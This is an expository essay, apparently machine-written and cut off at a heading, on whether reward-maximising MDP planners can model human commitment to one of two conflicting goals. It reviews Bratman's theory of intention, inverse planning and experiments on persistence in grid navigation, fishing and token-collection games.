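# Whether reward-maximising planners can model human planning under conflicting desires

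## Reward-maximising planners, conflicting desires and intentions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent who makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation in which the next one arises. Operations researchers and computer scientists use MDPs to work out what an agent should do. Cognitive scientists use them to model people, representing a person's desires as rewards and computing which actions bring the highest expected total reward. An agent who chooses actions this way is a reward-maximising planner. How well such a planner models a person is an open question, and it is hardest to avoid when the person's desires conflict.

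A hungry person stands midway between two equally good restaurants and can eat at only one. Philosophers call this puzzle Buridan's ass, after the animal that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A person would pick a restaurant and set off, say to the west. On the reward-maximising account, only her position has changed, and the western restaurant is now the better choice only because it is nearer. On the rival account, she has also formed an intention, a settled choice of one goal that guides what she does later and resists reconsideration. The two accounts predict different behaviour only when something disturbs the walk.

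### The Markov decision process

An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state s describes the situation, here the person's location. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is the agent's numerical gain or loss at that step. "Markov" means that transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

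Rewards arrive one step at a time, but the planner maximises their total, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value V(s) of a state is the largest total that the agent can expect from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

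The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values barely change. For each action a, the expression inside the braces is that action's value, Q(s, a).

A flawless planner always takes the action with the highest Q. People make slips, so modellers usually let the choice vary:

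P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The Boltzmann, or softmax, planner is more likely to choose better actions, and the parameter β sets how strongly it favours them. It acts almost at random when β is near zero and almost always takes the best action when β is large.

### A street of three cells

A small example shows how these formulas apply to two desires. The street is a strip of three cells with a restaurant beyond each end, and every move succeeds. Reaching either restaurant earns a reward of 30, each move carries a penalty of 1/30, γ = 0.9 and β = 2.5. These values come from *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared people and planners on this problem.

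From cell 1, a step west reaches the meal and is worth 30 − 1/30 = 29.97. From cell 2, a step west incurs a penalty of 1/30 and leads to cell 1, so it is worth −1/30 + 0.9 × 29.97 = 26.94. By symmetry, a step east from cell 2 is worth the same. Turning back east at cell 1 is worth −1/30 + 0.9 × 26.94 = 24.21.

| Cell | Value of going west | Value of going east | Chance of going west |
|---|---|---|---|
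| 1 (beside the western restaurant) | 29.97 | 24.21 | 0.9999994 |
| 2 (middle) | 26.94 | 26.94 | 0.5 |
| 3 (beside the eastern restaurant) | 24.21 | 29.97 | 0.0000006 |

At cell 1 the two actions differ in value by 5.76. Multiplying by β gives 14.4, and e to the power 14.4 is about 1.8 million, so the planner walks on about 1.8 million times for each time it turns back. Nearly all of this difference comes from the discount. Close to a restaurant, an extra step reduces the value by about 3 units, and the penalty for moving accounts for roughly a hundredth of that. The discount also makes the planner less reliable at a distance. Ten cells from a lone restaurant, with the same β, the odds that it steps in the right direction are only about 260 to 1.

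Each cell has a single value that reflects both restaurants, but their rewards do not add up to 60, because the walker can have only one dinner. *Intention beyond Desire*, an earlier conference version of the Cheng study, defined conflicting desires as a reward function, like this one, that gives positive rewards for more than one state. If one step in ten slips and carries the walker the opposite way, a slip from the middle cell leaves her no worse off, because cell 3 is worth as much as cell 1. Someone set on eating at the western restaurant would see the same slip as a setback.

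The planner also chooses afresh in every state. If it steps west from the middle and a gust of wind blows it back, its chance of going west is again one half, regardless of its first step. If the gust instead carries it on to cell 3, it will almost certainly eat in the east. Changing β cannot break the tie in the middle, because β sets how strongly the planner favours higher-valued actions, and the two actions there have equal value.

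### Intentions as settled plans

Many philosophers once thought that desires and beliefs were enough to explain action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Donald Davidson's early view that when we mention the intention with which someone acts, we are redescribing the action in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief, not referring to a further state of mind. An MDP fits this view well, with rewards representing desires and transition probabilities representing beliefs.

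The philosopher Michael Bratman rejected the reduction in his 1984 paper *Two Faces of Intention*. "We are planning creatures", he wrote, and he noted that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive, as in the case of the two restaurants. The plan then guides their later conduct and coordinates their activities in ways that ordinary desires do not. If the person's desires for the two restaurants were equally strong before the choice and remain so after it, those desires cannot be what keeps the person heading west.

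Bratman's 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which fix some things and leave others for later. The person in the street can settle on the western restaurant without having chosen a dish or a way home. Once she has settled, the intention controls what she does when the time comes. She also regards the question of where to eat as closed unless something reopens it, and she reasons from her decision when making further plans. For example, she can tell a friend where to meet her, which would not be sensible if she merely liked the place.

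Plans are also subject to standards that do not apply to desires. Bratman (2016) names consistency among plans, coherence between ends and means, and stability over time. A hungry person is not at fault for wanting two dinners, but she would be if she intended to eat both while believing that she could manage only one. Bratman does not assume that these standards have authority, and he grants that inconsistent intentions can sometimes seem the better way to pursue one's ends. An MDP does not distinguish wanting from intending, because it can represent both only in the reward function.

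Cheng and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm that shows another difference between desire and intention. Tom wants his uncle dead and sets out to buy poison. On the way he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Tom's desire has been fulfilled, but he has not carried out his intention to poison his uncle. If the reward depended only on the uncle being dead, Tom would still receive all of it.

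Ordinary speakers distinguish desires from intentions in much the same way. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) gave 206 undergraduates short sentences with the verb missing. In one, Carl ___ to make a large charity donation. When the clause followed a reason for giving, and so came at the end of Carl's reasoning, 97 per cent filled the gap with a verb of intention such as "decided" or "planned". When Carl was still finding out about charities, 43 per cent did. This result is evidence that the distinction is not a philosopher's invention. It cannot settle whether the mind has two kinds of state, because Malle and Knobe studied how people use the two concepts and expressly left aside what desires and intentions really are.

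Computer scientists turned the philosophical account into specifications. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. In the strictest case, which *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes as fanatical commitment, the agent keeps the goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. In a milder version, the goal depends on some further belief or aim, and the agent may also drop the goal when it no longer holds that belief or aim. If a fanatical agent on the strip of three cells is heading for the western restaurant and the wind carries it to cell 3, it turns round and walks three cells to get there, although the eastern restaurant is a single step away. In the planner's accounting, this is a loss of 5.76 units.

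*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) motivates such an agent with a story about a household robot named Bobby, modelled on one of Cohen and Levesque's. Bobby is sent out for beer, meets someone who wants the house cleaned, goes home for the mop, is then asked to clear snow off a car, and finishes nothing. A later version of its software puts every errand off until just before the deadline and arrives after the shop has shut, and another cannot reschedule when tasks collide. An agent can therefore fail because its commitment is too weak or too rigid. The paper also formalises the ban on incompatible intentions. Bobby has enough money for food or cleaning equipment, but not both. It may believe that each purchase is possible, but it can only hold intentions that it believes it can carry out together.

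None of these accounts makes commitment absolute, except in the fanatical case. Cheng and colleagues list two ordinary ways in which intentions lapse: people's resolve weakens, as it does with most New Year's resolutions, and they plan again when they learn something new. These accounts therefore predict only that people should be less flexible than a reward-maximising planner because of a bias towards the goal they have already chosen, and commitment can be measured as that bias.

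### From planning to reading minds

MDPs entered the study of human action largely through research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want and believe. Much of that research rests on a principle of rationality: observers expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, made the principle exact, building on a first version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). Their observer assumes that the person watched is a Boltzmann planner in an MDP, and applies Bayes' rule to run the planner backwards:

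P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

In this method, called inverse planning, the last term is the prior, which is how probable each goal was before the person moved. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be for a planner with that goal.

Suppose an observer sees a person step west from the middle of the strip of three cells, with a prior of one half for each restaurant. If she wants only the western restaurant, the step west is worth 26.94 to her and the step east 21.76. If she wants only the eastern one, the values are swapped. With β at 2.5, this one step makes the observer almost certain that she wants the western restaurant. An observer who assumes that people are very erratic, with β at 0.1, raises that probability only from 50 to 63 per cent. The observer's conclusion therefore depends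 on the planner assumed as well as on the steps observed.

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals, and judged how likely each goal was. Their judgements reflected fine details, such as gaps in walls. When the dot went round a wall with a gap in it, viewers rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, since a dot heading there would have taken the short cut. The model that fitted best allowed the goal to change along the way, with a prior probability of 0.25 after each action.

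Two features of this evidence limit its bearing on conflicting desires. First, the experimenters drew the paths and the participants only judged them, so close agreement between model and judgements supports the claim that people *interpret* others as roughly efficient planners, but leaves open whether people plan that way themselves. Second, the dot had only one goal at a time. Even the model with changing goals replaces one goal with another and never weighs two at once, so the agent it models has already chosen. Cheng and colleagues object more broadly that most work in this tradition gives the agent a single desired state as the only source of positive reward, which leaves out the case where desire and intention should differ.

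The method still spread. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended it to social goals, so that an observer could infer whether one agent was helping or hindering another. Later researchers used MDPs to model cooperation and communication. Computer scientists call the same inversion inverse reinforcement learning, which Baker and colleagues treat as another term for inverse planning and credit to Ng and Russell (2000). In inverse reinforcement learning, the aim is for a machine to infer the rewards that would explain observed behaviour.

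Most theory-of-mind researchers who used MDPs did not claim that people solve Bellman equations in their heads. Cheng and colleagues say the MDP served as a practical solver and a convenient way to capture the fact that human actions are largely rational given beliefs and desires. That defence is fair up to a point, since a model can be useful without copying the steps of a mental process. But it does have to get something right, and researchers have differed on what that should be.

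### Three ways to stand in for a person

One demand is that the planner *reproduce what people do*. On the same map with the same two restaurants, it should take paths similar to theirs and make similar choices after a disturbance. Researchers can test this behavioural claim by comparing trajectories.

A second use of the planner is to infer a person's goal. This requires less accuracy about the path, because the observer only has to identify the right restaurant. A planner that wrongly predicts what the person does at crossroads may still work. If the hungry woman walks straight west for six cells, an observer could assume any of a wide range of planners and still infer that she is heading for the western restaurant, even with several planners that would have taken a different route. The inference goes wrong when she chooses differently from the assumed planner at the step that is most informative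 about her goal.

The planner can also serve to *represent what a person wants*, so that someone else can act on her behalf. A reward function that predicts her behaviour well may still misdescribe her desires. Suppose that she likes two restaurants equally, and keeps walking towards the western one after the wind has carried her nearer to the eastern one. A modeller can match her path by raising the reward for the western restaurant from 30 to 60, but the new model then wrongly implies that she likes the food there twice as much. Comparing paths also cannot show whether having settled on the west is itself something she cares about.

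### The grid experiments

Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to test whether a reward-maximising planner reproduces what people do. In four of these experiments, people used arrow keys to steer a hungry figure around a map of 15 by 15 cells. Each map had two equally desirable destinations, which were restaurants in most of the experiments and dots to eat in the last. The basic instruction was to reach either one as soon as possible in the fewest steps, and participants could earn a bonus for efficiency. Some maps had barriers. In all but the last experiment, a random drift sometimes pushed the figure into a neighbouring cell, and participants knew this could happen.

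The instructions never mentioned intention or commitment, and sticking to a destination could make a participant's performance worse. Cheng and colleagues compare this to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and have difficulty when the word names a different colour. This difficulty is informative because reading the word doesn't help with the task. Similarly, a participant who commits to one restaurant when the instructions reward only speed has presumably done so unprompted.

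On the same maps, the researchers ran a softmax MDP with the rewards, discount and β given above. Its state consisted only of the figure's two coordinates, which gives 225 states on a bare map, and it used the true probability of a drift. The researchers did not tune β to the participants but took the value of 2.5 from earlier theory-of-mind models. These included one by Baker and colleagues, in which each move had a negative reward until the agent reached its goal, and reaching it brought no separate reward. Because β multiplies values, 2.5 implies a different degree of reliability when the rewards are on a different scale. The number is therefore a poor measure of how careful human players are, though this hardly matters for the comparison that Cheng and colleagues wanted to make.

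That comparison depends on a few specially designed choices. In some, the two options have equal expected value, so the planner should choose each equally often, whatever β is. In others, the player's original goal has become the worse option, so the planner should usually abandon it. A committed player should favour the earlier goal in both kinds of choice. People did favour it, and they also showed signs of commitment at crossroads and between successive goals, while the planner showed no such bias. Nothing in this MDP would cause a preference between equally valuable options. An intention could cause one, but so could the effort of making a new plan.

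## Keeping to a goal after it has become the worse one

Goal perseverance means continuing towards the original goal after it is no longer the better option. The woman on her way to the western restaurant shows it if a gust carries her closer to the eastern one and she turns back west anyway. A reward-maximising planner, which makes a new choice in every state, should nearly always go to the eastern one instead.

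### A push that costs two steps

On the maps in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the hungry figure starts equally far from the two restaurants. Suppose one is up and to the left, the other is up and to the right, and each is 10 steps away. The figure cannot move diagonally. A step up brings it closer to both restaurants, so an onlooker learns nothing about where it is going. A step left brings it closer to one and farther from the other, so it reveals a destination.

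If the player's first move is to the left, the left-hand restaurant is normally then 9 steps away and the right-hand one 11. But if a drift cancels the move and puts the figure one cell to the right of its starting point, the left-hand restaurant is 11 steps away and the right-hand one 9, so persisting takes two extra steps. The difference is the same however late the player turns, because every step up shortens both distances equally. After four steps up, for example, the same push leaves the left-hand restaurant 7 steps away and the right-hand one 5.

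If we ignore further drifts and use the same rewards and discount as on the strip of three cells, a restaurant 9 steps away is worth 12.71 and one 11 steps away is worth 10.23. Moving either up or right brings the planner closer to the right-hand restaurant. With β at 2.5, each of these moves is about 490 times as likely as the step back to the left. Even that step back would only return the planner to the midline, where it would choose again.

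### The drift on the tenth map

Fifty students at Zhejiang University each played ten maps, with both restaurants 8 to 12 steps from the start. On the first nine, a random drift replaced about one move in ten, or about one move per trip. On the tenth, Cheng and colleagues timed the drift to occur at the first step that revealed a destination and made it push the figure the opposite way. The earlier maps helped disguise this change. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported anything different about the last map or suspected that the drift was deliberate.

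Thirty-five of the 50 players (70 per cent) went on to the restaurant they had first turned towards, while none of the 50 planner runs did. A handful of human slips would be enough to produce a difference from zero, so it is more informative to compare the players with chance. Players who stopped caring about the distances and chose again at random would return to their first restaurant half the time. The observed 35 out of 50 is well above that (p = 0.003), so players favoured the restaurant that had become the worse one.

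The other 15 players switched. Cheng and colleagues suggest slips, weak resolve and sensible replanning as possible reasons, and the intention account allows all three. The account therefore fits both groups of players, and nobody could have used it to predict the 70 per cent figure.

Cheng and colleagues first reported the effect in 2021, calling it "disruption resistance". In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 50 new players, each alone in a private room. Of these, 28 players (56 per cent) persisted. The researchers count this as a replication because the share is far above the planner's, which is zero. The result is weaker evidence that more than half of players persist, since 50 tosses of a fair coin give at least 28 heads about a quarter of the time. Two samples of this size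 often differ by as much as the 70 and 56 per cent found in the two experiments. Combined, they give 63 persisters out of 100, modestly above one half.

General carelessness explains these numbers poorly. On the nine maps with random drifts, players in the replication averaged only half a step more than the shortest possible route. On the last map they averaged 1.24 steps more. If 56 per cent of them wasted two steps each by persisting, that alone would account for 1.12 of the 1.24.

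The players' efficiency matters because the planner's score of zero depends on its discount. Without the discount, two extra steps would reduce its reward by only 2/30, or 0.07 units, and each step towards the nearer restaurant would be only about 1.2 times as likely as the step back. This planner might well end up at the original restaurant, but it would also move back and forth on every other map, which people did not do.

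### Accidents that produced a tie

By chance, some random drifts on the first nine maps had the same effect as the engineered drift on the tenth. They reversed which restaurant was closer, which a one-cell drift on an open map can do only if the figure is on the midline. This happened on 14 human trips, and the player still reached the original restaurant on 12 of them. The planner reached it on none of its 10 such trips. More often, a drift pushed the figure back to the midline after it had moved one cell to the side, leaving the restaurants equally far away. Players then chose the original on 30 of 41 trips, and the planner chose it on 26 of 52.

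Cheng and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of tie in a later experiment with 20 new players. They arranged barriers to create an "ambiguity zone", where the figure is always equally far from both restaurants. A player who takes an efficient route leaves the zone at the tenth step and only then reveals a destination. On the last of 289 maps, a drift moved the figure back into the zone as soon as it left. Nineteen of the 20 players still went on to their original restaurant, compared with 11 of 20 planner runs.

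| What the drift did | Extra steps to keep the original goal | Human trips that kept it | Planner trips that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered push past the midline | 2 | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Random drift past the midline | At least 2 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Random drift back to equal distances | 0 | 30 of 41 | 26 of 52 |
| Engineered push back into the ambiguity zone | 0 | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

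In the ambiguity zone, the push only undid the revealing step. The two restaurants were level again, so a player who returned to her first choice lost nothing. Using her earlier choice to break the tie was as efficient as choosing at random, which is in effect what the planner does. The result of 19 out of 20 is therefore evidence that earlier choices influence later ones, but not that anyone made a mistake. On the open map, the push carried the figure past the point where the restaurants were level, so the 35 players who persisted with their first choice did worse than if they had switched.

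How often players persisted had no obvious relation to the number of extra steps it took. They persisted more often in the ambiguity zone, where doing so added no steps, than on the tenth map, where it added two. Among the random drifts the pattern was reversed, although 14 trips are too few to support a firm conclusion. The experiments also differed in their maps and in how much practice the players had.

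Players who revealed their choice later were also more likely to finish at their original restaurant. Across all ten maps, each extra step before the turn multiplied the odds of this by 1.22, so turning five steps later multiplied them by about 2.7. Cheng and colleagues treat the delay as time spent deliberating and conclude that longer deliberation strengthens commitment.

A simpler explanation is that a player who turns late has fewer steps left, and so fewer chances of a random drift that makes the other restaurant more attractive. On a ten-step trip, a player who turns at the first step has nine left, compared with two for a player who turns at the eighth. Running the same regression on the planner's trips would show how much of the effect comes from this alone.

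### Goals that need almost no planning

On a grid, changing restaurants means planning a new route, even if it is a short one. In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) removed nearly all of the planning. In their first experiment, 56 adults on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read four illustrated stories, each about two characters in equal distress. In one story, one family of kittens is hungry and another is lost. Participants chose whom to help, and helping meant doing a dull job, such as clicking 5 or 20 times, or typing a short or a long paragraph. Twenty-nine participants saw both jobs before choosing. The other 27 chose first, then learned that helping the character they had chosen required the longer job and helping the other required the shorter one. The survey then asked whether they were ready to start or wanted to switch.

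People who saw the jobs in advance took the harder one in an average of 1.14 out of four stories, compared with 2.89 for people who had already chosen. Nobody had done any work when asked, so sunk costs cannot explain the difference.

Chu and Schulz then gave much the same task to 42 children aged 4 to 6 over video calls, with easy or hard drawings to copy instead of buttons to click. The averages were 1.14 and 2.81. The researchers excluded any child who couldn't tell during practice which drawings were harder. The figures are provisional because the researchers were still collecting data when they published, and planned to test 60 children.

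Asking people whether they want to switch may itself encourage them to stay. To check this, Chu and Schulz had 41 more adults choose a character to help in each of four stories, then asked them the question. In two of the stories, the adults learned before answering that the character they had chosen no longer needed help. They persisted in an average of 0.85 of these two stories, compared with 1.41 of the other two. Among 21 more children, about half the planned number, the average fell from 1.5 to 1.0. The wording of the question therefore cannot explain the whole effect. It may explain some of it, because adults still took the longer job in more than 40 per cent of the stories where the chosen character no longer needed help, when they had no evident reason to prefer it.

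I would give more weight to a problem with the comparison between people who saw the jobs first and people who chose first.

 

Chu and Schulz designed the stories so that about half of the participants would choose each character, but individual participants could still prefer one. Someone who cares a little more about lost kittens than hungry ones may reasonably click 15 more times to help them. The harder job was always for the participant's favourite when people chose before seeing the jobs, but only about half the time when they saw the jobs first.

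If all 1.14 hard choices came from a preference of this kind, such preferences would exist in about 2.28 of the four stories, and a pure reward-maximiser who chose first would also persist in 2.28. The adults persisted in 2.89 stories and the children in 2.81. The 2.28 is an upper limit, because some of the hard choices were presumably careless, but the remaining effect could be much smaller than the raw comparison suggests. Chu and Schulz note that people may feel loyal to the particular animals they have offered to help. This problem does not arise in the grid, because its two restaurants differ only in location.

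### Other reasons to carry on

Each player met the engineered drift only once, because repeating it might have revealed the manipulation. One observation per player cannot distinguish a population in which 70 per cent always persist from one in which everybody persists 70 per cent of the time. It also doesn't show whether players would learn to switch after taking the two extra steps a few times. Players in the ambiguity zone returned to their first choice despite 288 maps of practice, but returning took no extra steps, so they had no reason to learn to switch.

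The stakes were also tiny. Persisting added only two key presses, and although the instructions tied a bonus to efficient play, every player in the first experiment received the same 5 yuan. A person could reasonably decide that two steps were not worth thinking about. That would explain why players accepted the extra steps, but not why they favoured the farther restaurant, so something else must have led them to choose it.

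The pull could be very slight. Because only one size of loss was tested, we can't tell whether the pull would survive a push of three or four cells, which would mean a loss of six or eight steps. Chu and Schulz expect people to switch when the difference in cost becomes extreme, and they call for experiments that vary costs and rewards gradually.

Players may not have known they were heading for the farther restaurant. After the engineered drift, the figure stood one cell on the wrong side of the midline. A player could easily see that she had slipped, but to see that the other restaurant was now closer, she had to compare two distances of around ten cells. The questionnaire showed that nobody suspected the drift was engineered, but not whether players noticed that the other restaurant had become closer.

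In the replication, Cheng and colleagues argue that players otherwise navigated rationally, because they ended at the worse restaurant on only 1.8 per cent of the first nine maps. But drifts seldom reversed which restaurant was nearer on those maps, so a player who never checked the distances after setting off would have scored about as well. In the 2023 experiment, players kept to their original goal after a random reversal on 12 of the 450 trips (2.7 per cent).

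In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues gave players more time to think after every drift. The screen showed only a request to wait, for two seconds in one group and five in another. In both groups, 30 per cent kept to their goal after the engineered drift and the rest gave it up, as the planner does. Among players who had no pause, 70 per cent persisted. These are interim results from 20 players per group out of a planned 50, so each 30 per cent represents six people, but the drop suggests that more than half of the persistence on the tenth map depended on having to act at once.

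The remaining 30 per cent is well above the planner's zero, and a five-second pause reduced persistence no more than a two-second one. But it is also below one half, so these players as a group no longer favoured their original choice. The blank screen makes the result harder to interpret, because it gave players time without letting them study the map, and the interruption may have prompted some to reconsider when they would otherwise have continued.

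Players may also have assumed that they were supposed to finish what they had started. The instructions did not include this, but the assumption is plausible because many games use a sudden push as an obstacle for the player to overcome. A wish to impress an onlooker is a less likely motive in the replication, where players sat alone, although persistence rose to between 86 and 92 per cent when players had company or believed they did.

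Players could have learned from the first nine maps to keep heading for their original restaurant after a drift. About nine in ten random drifts left that restaurant as the closer one, so carrying on was usually the better choice, and players finished there 96 per cent of the time across the nine maps. A player who had learned to ignore drifts would persist on the tenth map even without any attachment to a particular restaurant. This habit cannot explain the choices in the kitten stories, which involved no drifts. On the grid, an engineered drift on the first map would show whether players persist before they could have learned to.

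## Persistence in long tasks whose pay-offs change

A trip on the grid took about ten key presses. Many goals that people stick to take much longer, and their value changes along the way. Researchers have built longer games to study such goals. Each player makes hundreds of decisions and loses money if they persist too long.

### Filling a net

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, gave 30 people a fishing game. Players filled a net with octopus, crab or fish, and earned 25 pence for each full net but nothing for a partly filled one. On each trial, the screen showed how much of each creature was available, and the player picked one. A net could hold only one kind of creature, so a player who switched from octopus to crab lost all the octopus in the net. Everyone played 300 trials in a brain scanner and another 100 outside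 it, so players earned more by filling each net in fewer trials.

Each creature's offer starts at around 6 units and drifts slightly from trial to trial. On any trial, it also has a 10 per cent chance of jumping up and a 10 per cent chance of jumping down. With three creatures, at least one offer jumps on about half of all trials.

Persisting is often the right decision in this game, because the creatures already in the net reduce the work that remains. Suppose the net holds 30 units and contains 12 of octopus. If octopus arrives at 6 units a trial, the player needs three more trials to fill the net. Starting again with crab at 10 units a trial would also take three. If octopus then drops to 2 units a trial, finishing with it takes nine trials, and switching to crab saves six trials. A reward-maximising planner considers the contents of the net only because they affect how long the net will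 take to fill.

This arithmetic assumes that the offers stay the same. Holton and colleagues compared their players with a tree-search model that allows the offers to change. The model simulates many possible futures, using the same statistics that generated the game, and picks the creature that fills the net soonest on average. They treat it as an approximation to the optimal policy. It predicted the players' choices better than three simpler rules, including one that always takes the largest offer and one that assumes the current offers will not change. The players were evidently looking ahead and taking possible changes in the offers into account.

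### How far players overstayed

They still persisted longer than the model. For every decision, the model gives the number of trials that switching would save, x, which is negative when switching would waste trials. Holton and colleagues used it to estimate each player's chance of switching:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x)))

Someone who followed the model with occasional random errors would be equally likely to switch or stay when x is zero. The persistence bias, −β₀/β₁, is the value of x at which a real player is equally likely to do either. A player with a bias of 3 switches only half the time when switching would save her three trials.

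All 30 players had a bias above zero. The reported test statistic, Z = 4.78, is the highest possible with 30 players and occurs only if every bias has the same sign. Everybody therefore persisted too long, some much more than others. The grid experiments could not have shown this, because they used one engineered drift per player. Players with a strong bias in one session tended to have a strong bias in the other (correlation 0.76, with a wide margin of error).

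The article plots each person's bias instead of giving an average, but a second study indicates how large the biases are. In that study, 23 people with brain injuries and 27 healthy people of similar age played the game online. Four of the patients had damage in a particular part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Their average bias was about 3 trials lower than the healthy group's and 3.8 trials lower than the other patients'. Unless these four switched too readily, healthy players were on average indifferent between staying and switching only when switching would save them at least three trials. This is a large bias, since a net took about seven trials to fill in the first study.

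A high score on this measure can come partly from attending little to the offers, because the measure divides β₀ by β₁. A player who responds half as strongly to the model's values gets twice the bias for the same β₀. Inattention does not seem to explain the difference between the patient groups, since Holton and colleagues found no difference in β₁.

The model could also be wrong about the best time to switch. A player who keeps a part-filled net can still abandon it on the next trial, but one who empties it cannot get the contents back. If the model undervalued the option to wait, sensible caution would look like a bias. In that case, players with less of the bias should have done worse, but they did not. The four patients and a fifth with damage nearby filled their nets in 0.76 fewer trials on average than the other patients, and were no slower than healthy players. Holton (2024) also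 reports in her doctoral thesis, *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit*, that players with a stronger bias tended to perform worse. Five patients is a very small sample, but both results suggest that at least some of the persistence was a real mistake, judged by performance in the game.

### Temptation and frustration

Players became more reluctant to switch, relative to the model, as their nets filled. Holton and colleagues separated two reasons for giving up a goal. "Temptation" is a rise in the value of an alternative, such as when crab becomes plentiful. "Frustration" is a fall in the value of the current goal, such as when octopus runs out. Both influenced players less as the net filled, but temptation faded faster. When the net was nearly full, a player was likely to ignore the crab but would still respond to the loss of octopus, though less readily than at the start.

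A Boltzmann planner cannot show this pattern, because its choice depends only on the difference between the values of its options. Making octopus three trials slower changes that difference by the same amount as making crab three trials faster, so the planner responds equally to both changes. Adding a fixed penalty for switching would make the planner persist longer, but its responses to the two changes would still be equal.

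Holton and colleagues attribute the pattern to selective attention. In the 100 trials outside the scanner, the three creatures appeared at random positions for half a second before each decision, and the player then clicked where each had been. Players knew their answers had no effect on the offers. They located the creature they were collecting faster and more accurately than the other two, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they pursued it. Players with a larger advantage for the current creature tended to have a stronger persistence bias (correlation 0.50).

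The memory test supports a slightly different claim from the choices, because players' memory for the goal improved as they pursued it but their memory for the alternatives did not get worse. They may have noticed the crab offer and given it little weight. The correlation also leaves open whether narrow attention makes people persist or settling on a goal makes them attend to it more.

### Suits that keep their progress

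A player who abandons a part-filled net loses her catch, and a dislike of that loss could by itself make her persist. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) designed a game without this loss. Players collected tokens in three suits, called cat, hat and car, and scored 10 points for every seven tokens of one suit. In each round they tried for one suit and either got a token or didn't. They could switch suits at any time without losing tokens, and return to an unfinished suit later.

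The game ran in blocks of 30 rounds. In some blocks, the best suit yielded a token 80 per cent of the time and the other two 20 per cent. In others, the figures were closer, such as 60 and 40 per cent. The best suit changed with each new block. Players knew that the probabilities had changed but had to find out which suit was now best.

A player loses nothing by switching suits, because a half-finished suit can wait until its tokens become plentiful again. A player who knew the probabilities and wanted the most points would therefore pursue the best suit in every block, except near the end of the game. Aenugu and O'Doherty compared people with a more lenient standard, a "prospective" agent that favours the suit it expects to complete soonest. Suppose a player has five cat tokens and two hat tokens when a new block makes hats the best suit. The last two cats would take ten rounds on average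 at 20 per cent, and the last five hats about six at 80 per cent, so the agent pursues hats. With six cats and no hats, it would finish the cats first, because one more cat takes five rounds on average and seven hats take nearly nine.

Even by this standard, people gave too much weight to past progress. In about 40 per cent of rounds the agent chose a suit other than the fullest, and in those rounds people chose the fullest suit more often than the agent's choice. They completed fewer suits as a result. In the first experiment, with 44 players, they did only slightly better than a simulated agent that always pursued the fullest suit, and in the second, with 49, they did not do reliably better. The shortfall was greatest in blocks with an 80–20 split and disappeared in those with a 60–40 split, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

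Players may have shown this bias partly because they did not realise how much better the best suit was. In a third experiment, 67 people learned the split at the start of each block, but not which suit was best. They completed more suits and chased the fullest one less often, though still more often than the prospective agent. Not knowing the odds therefore explains only part of the bias.

### Momentum as an equation

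Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum, which they define by analogy with physics:

momentum = progress made × current rate of progress

Progress corresponds to mass and the rate of progress to velocity. In their model, the value of goal g is

Q_g = v_g m_g + b_g

where m_g is the fraction of the goal completed, v_g is the person's current estimate of its speed, and b_g is a baseline that gives the goal some value before any progress. After each attempt, the person compares the goal's new value, discounted by γ, with its old one, and adjusts both estimates by a fraction α of the difference:

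δ = γQ_g(after) − Q_g(before)

v_g ← v_g + αδm_g

b_g ← b_g + αδ

An attempt that yields no token leaves m_g unchanged, so δ is slightly negative and the estimates fall a little. If both suits start with v at 0.5 and b at 0.1, the starting values Aenugu and O'Doherty used, then for the player with five cats and two hats the cat suit is worth 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.1 = 0.457 and the hat suit 0.5 × 2/7 + 0.1 = 0.243. With α at 0.4 and γ at 0.9, the settings of one of their simulations, each failure reduces the cat suit's value by about 6 per cent, so it takes 11 failures in a row to bring it below the hat suit's. When the chance of a cat token is 20 per cent, a run of 11 failures occurs less than one time in ten, so the player will usually get another cat first, which raises the value again.

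These equations involve no prediction of future rounds. A momentum-based player only updates two numbers for the suit she has just tried, while the prospective agent has to estimate each suit's probability and then project it forward round by round to the end of the suit.

### The rival models

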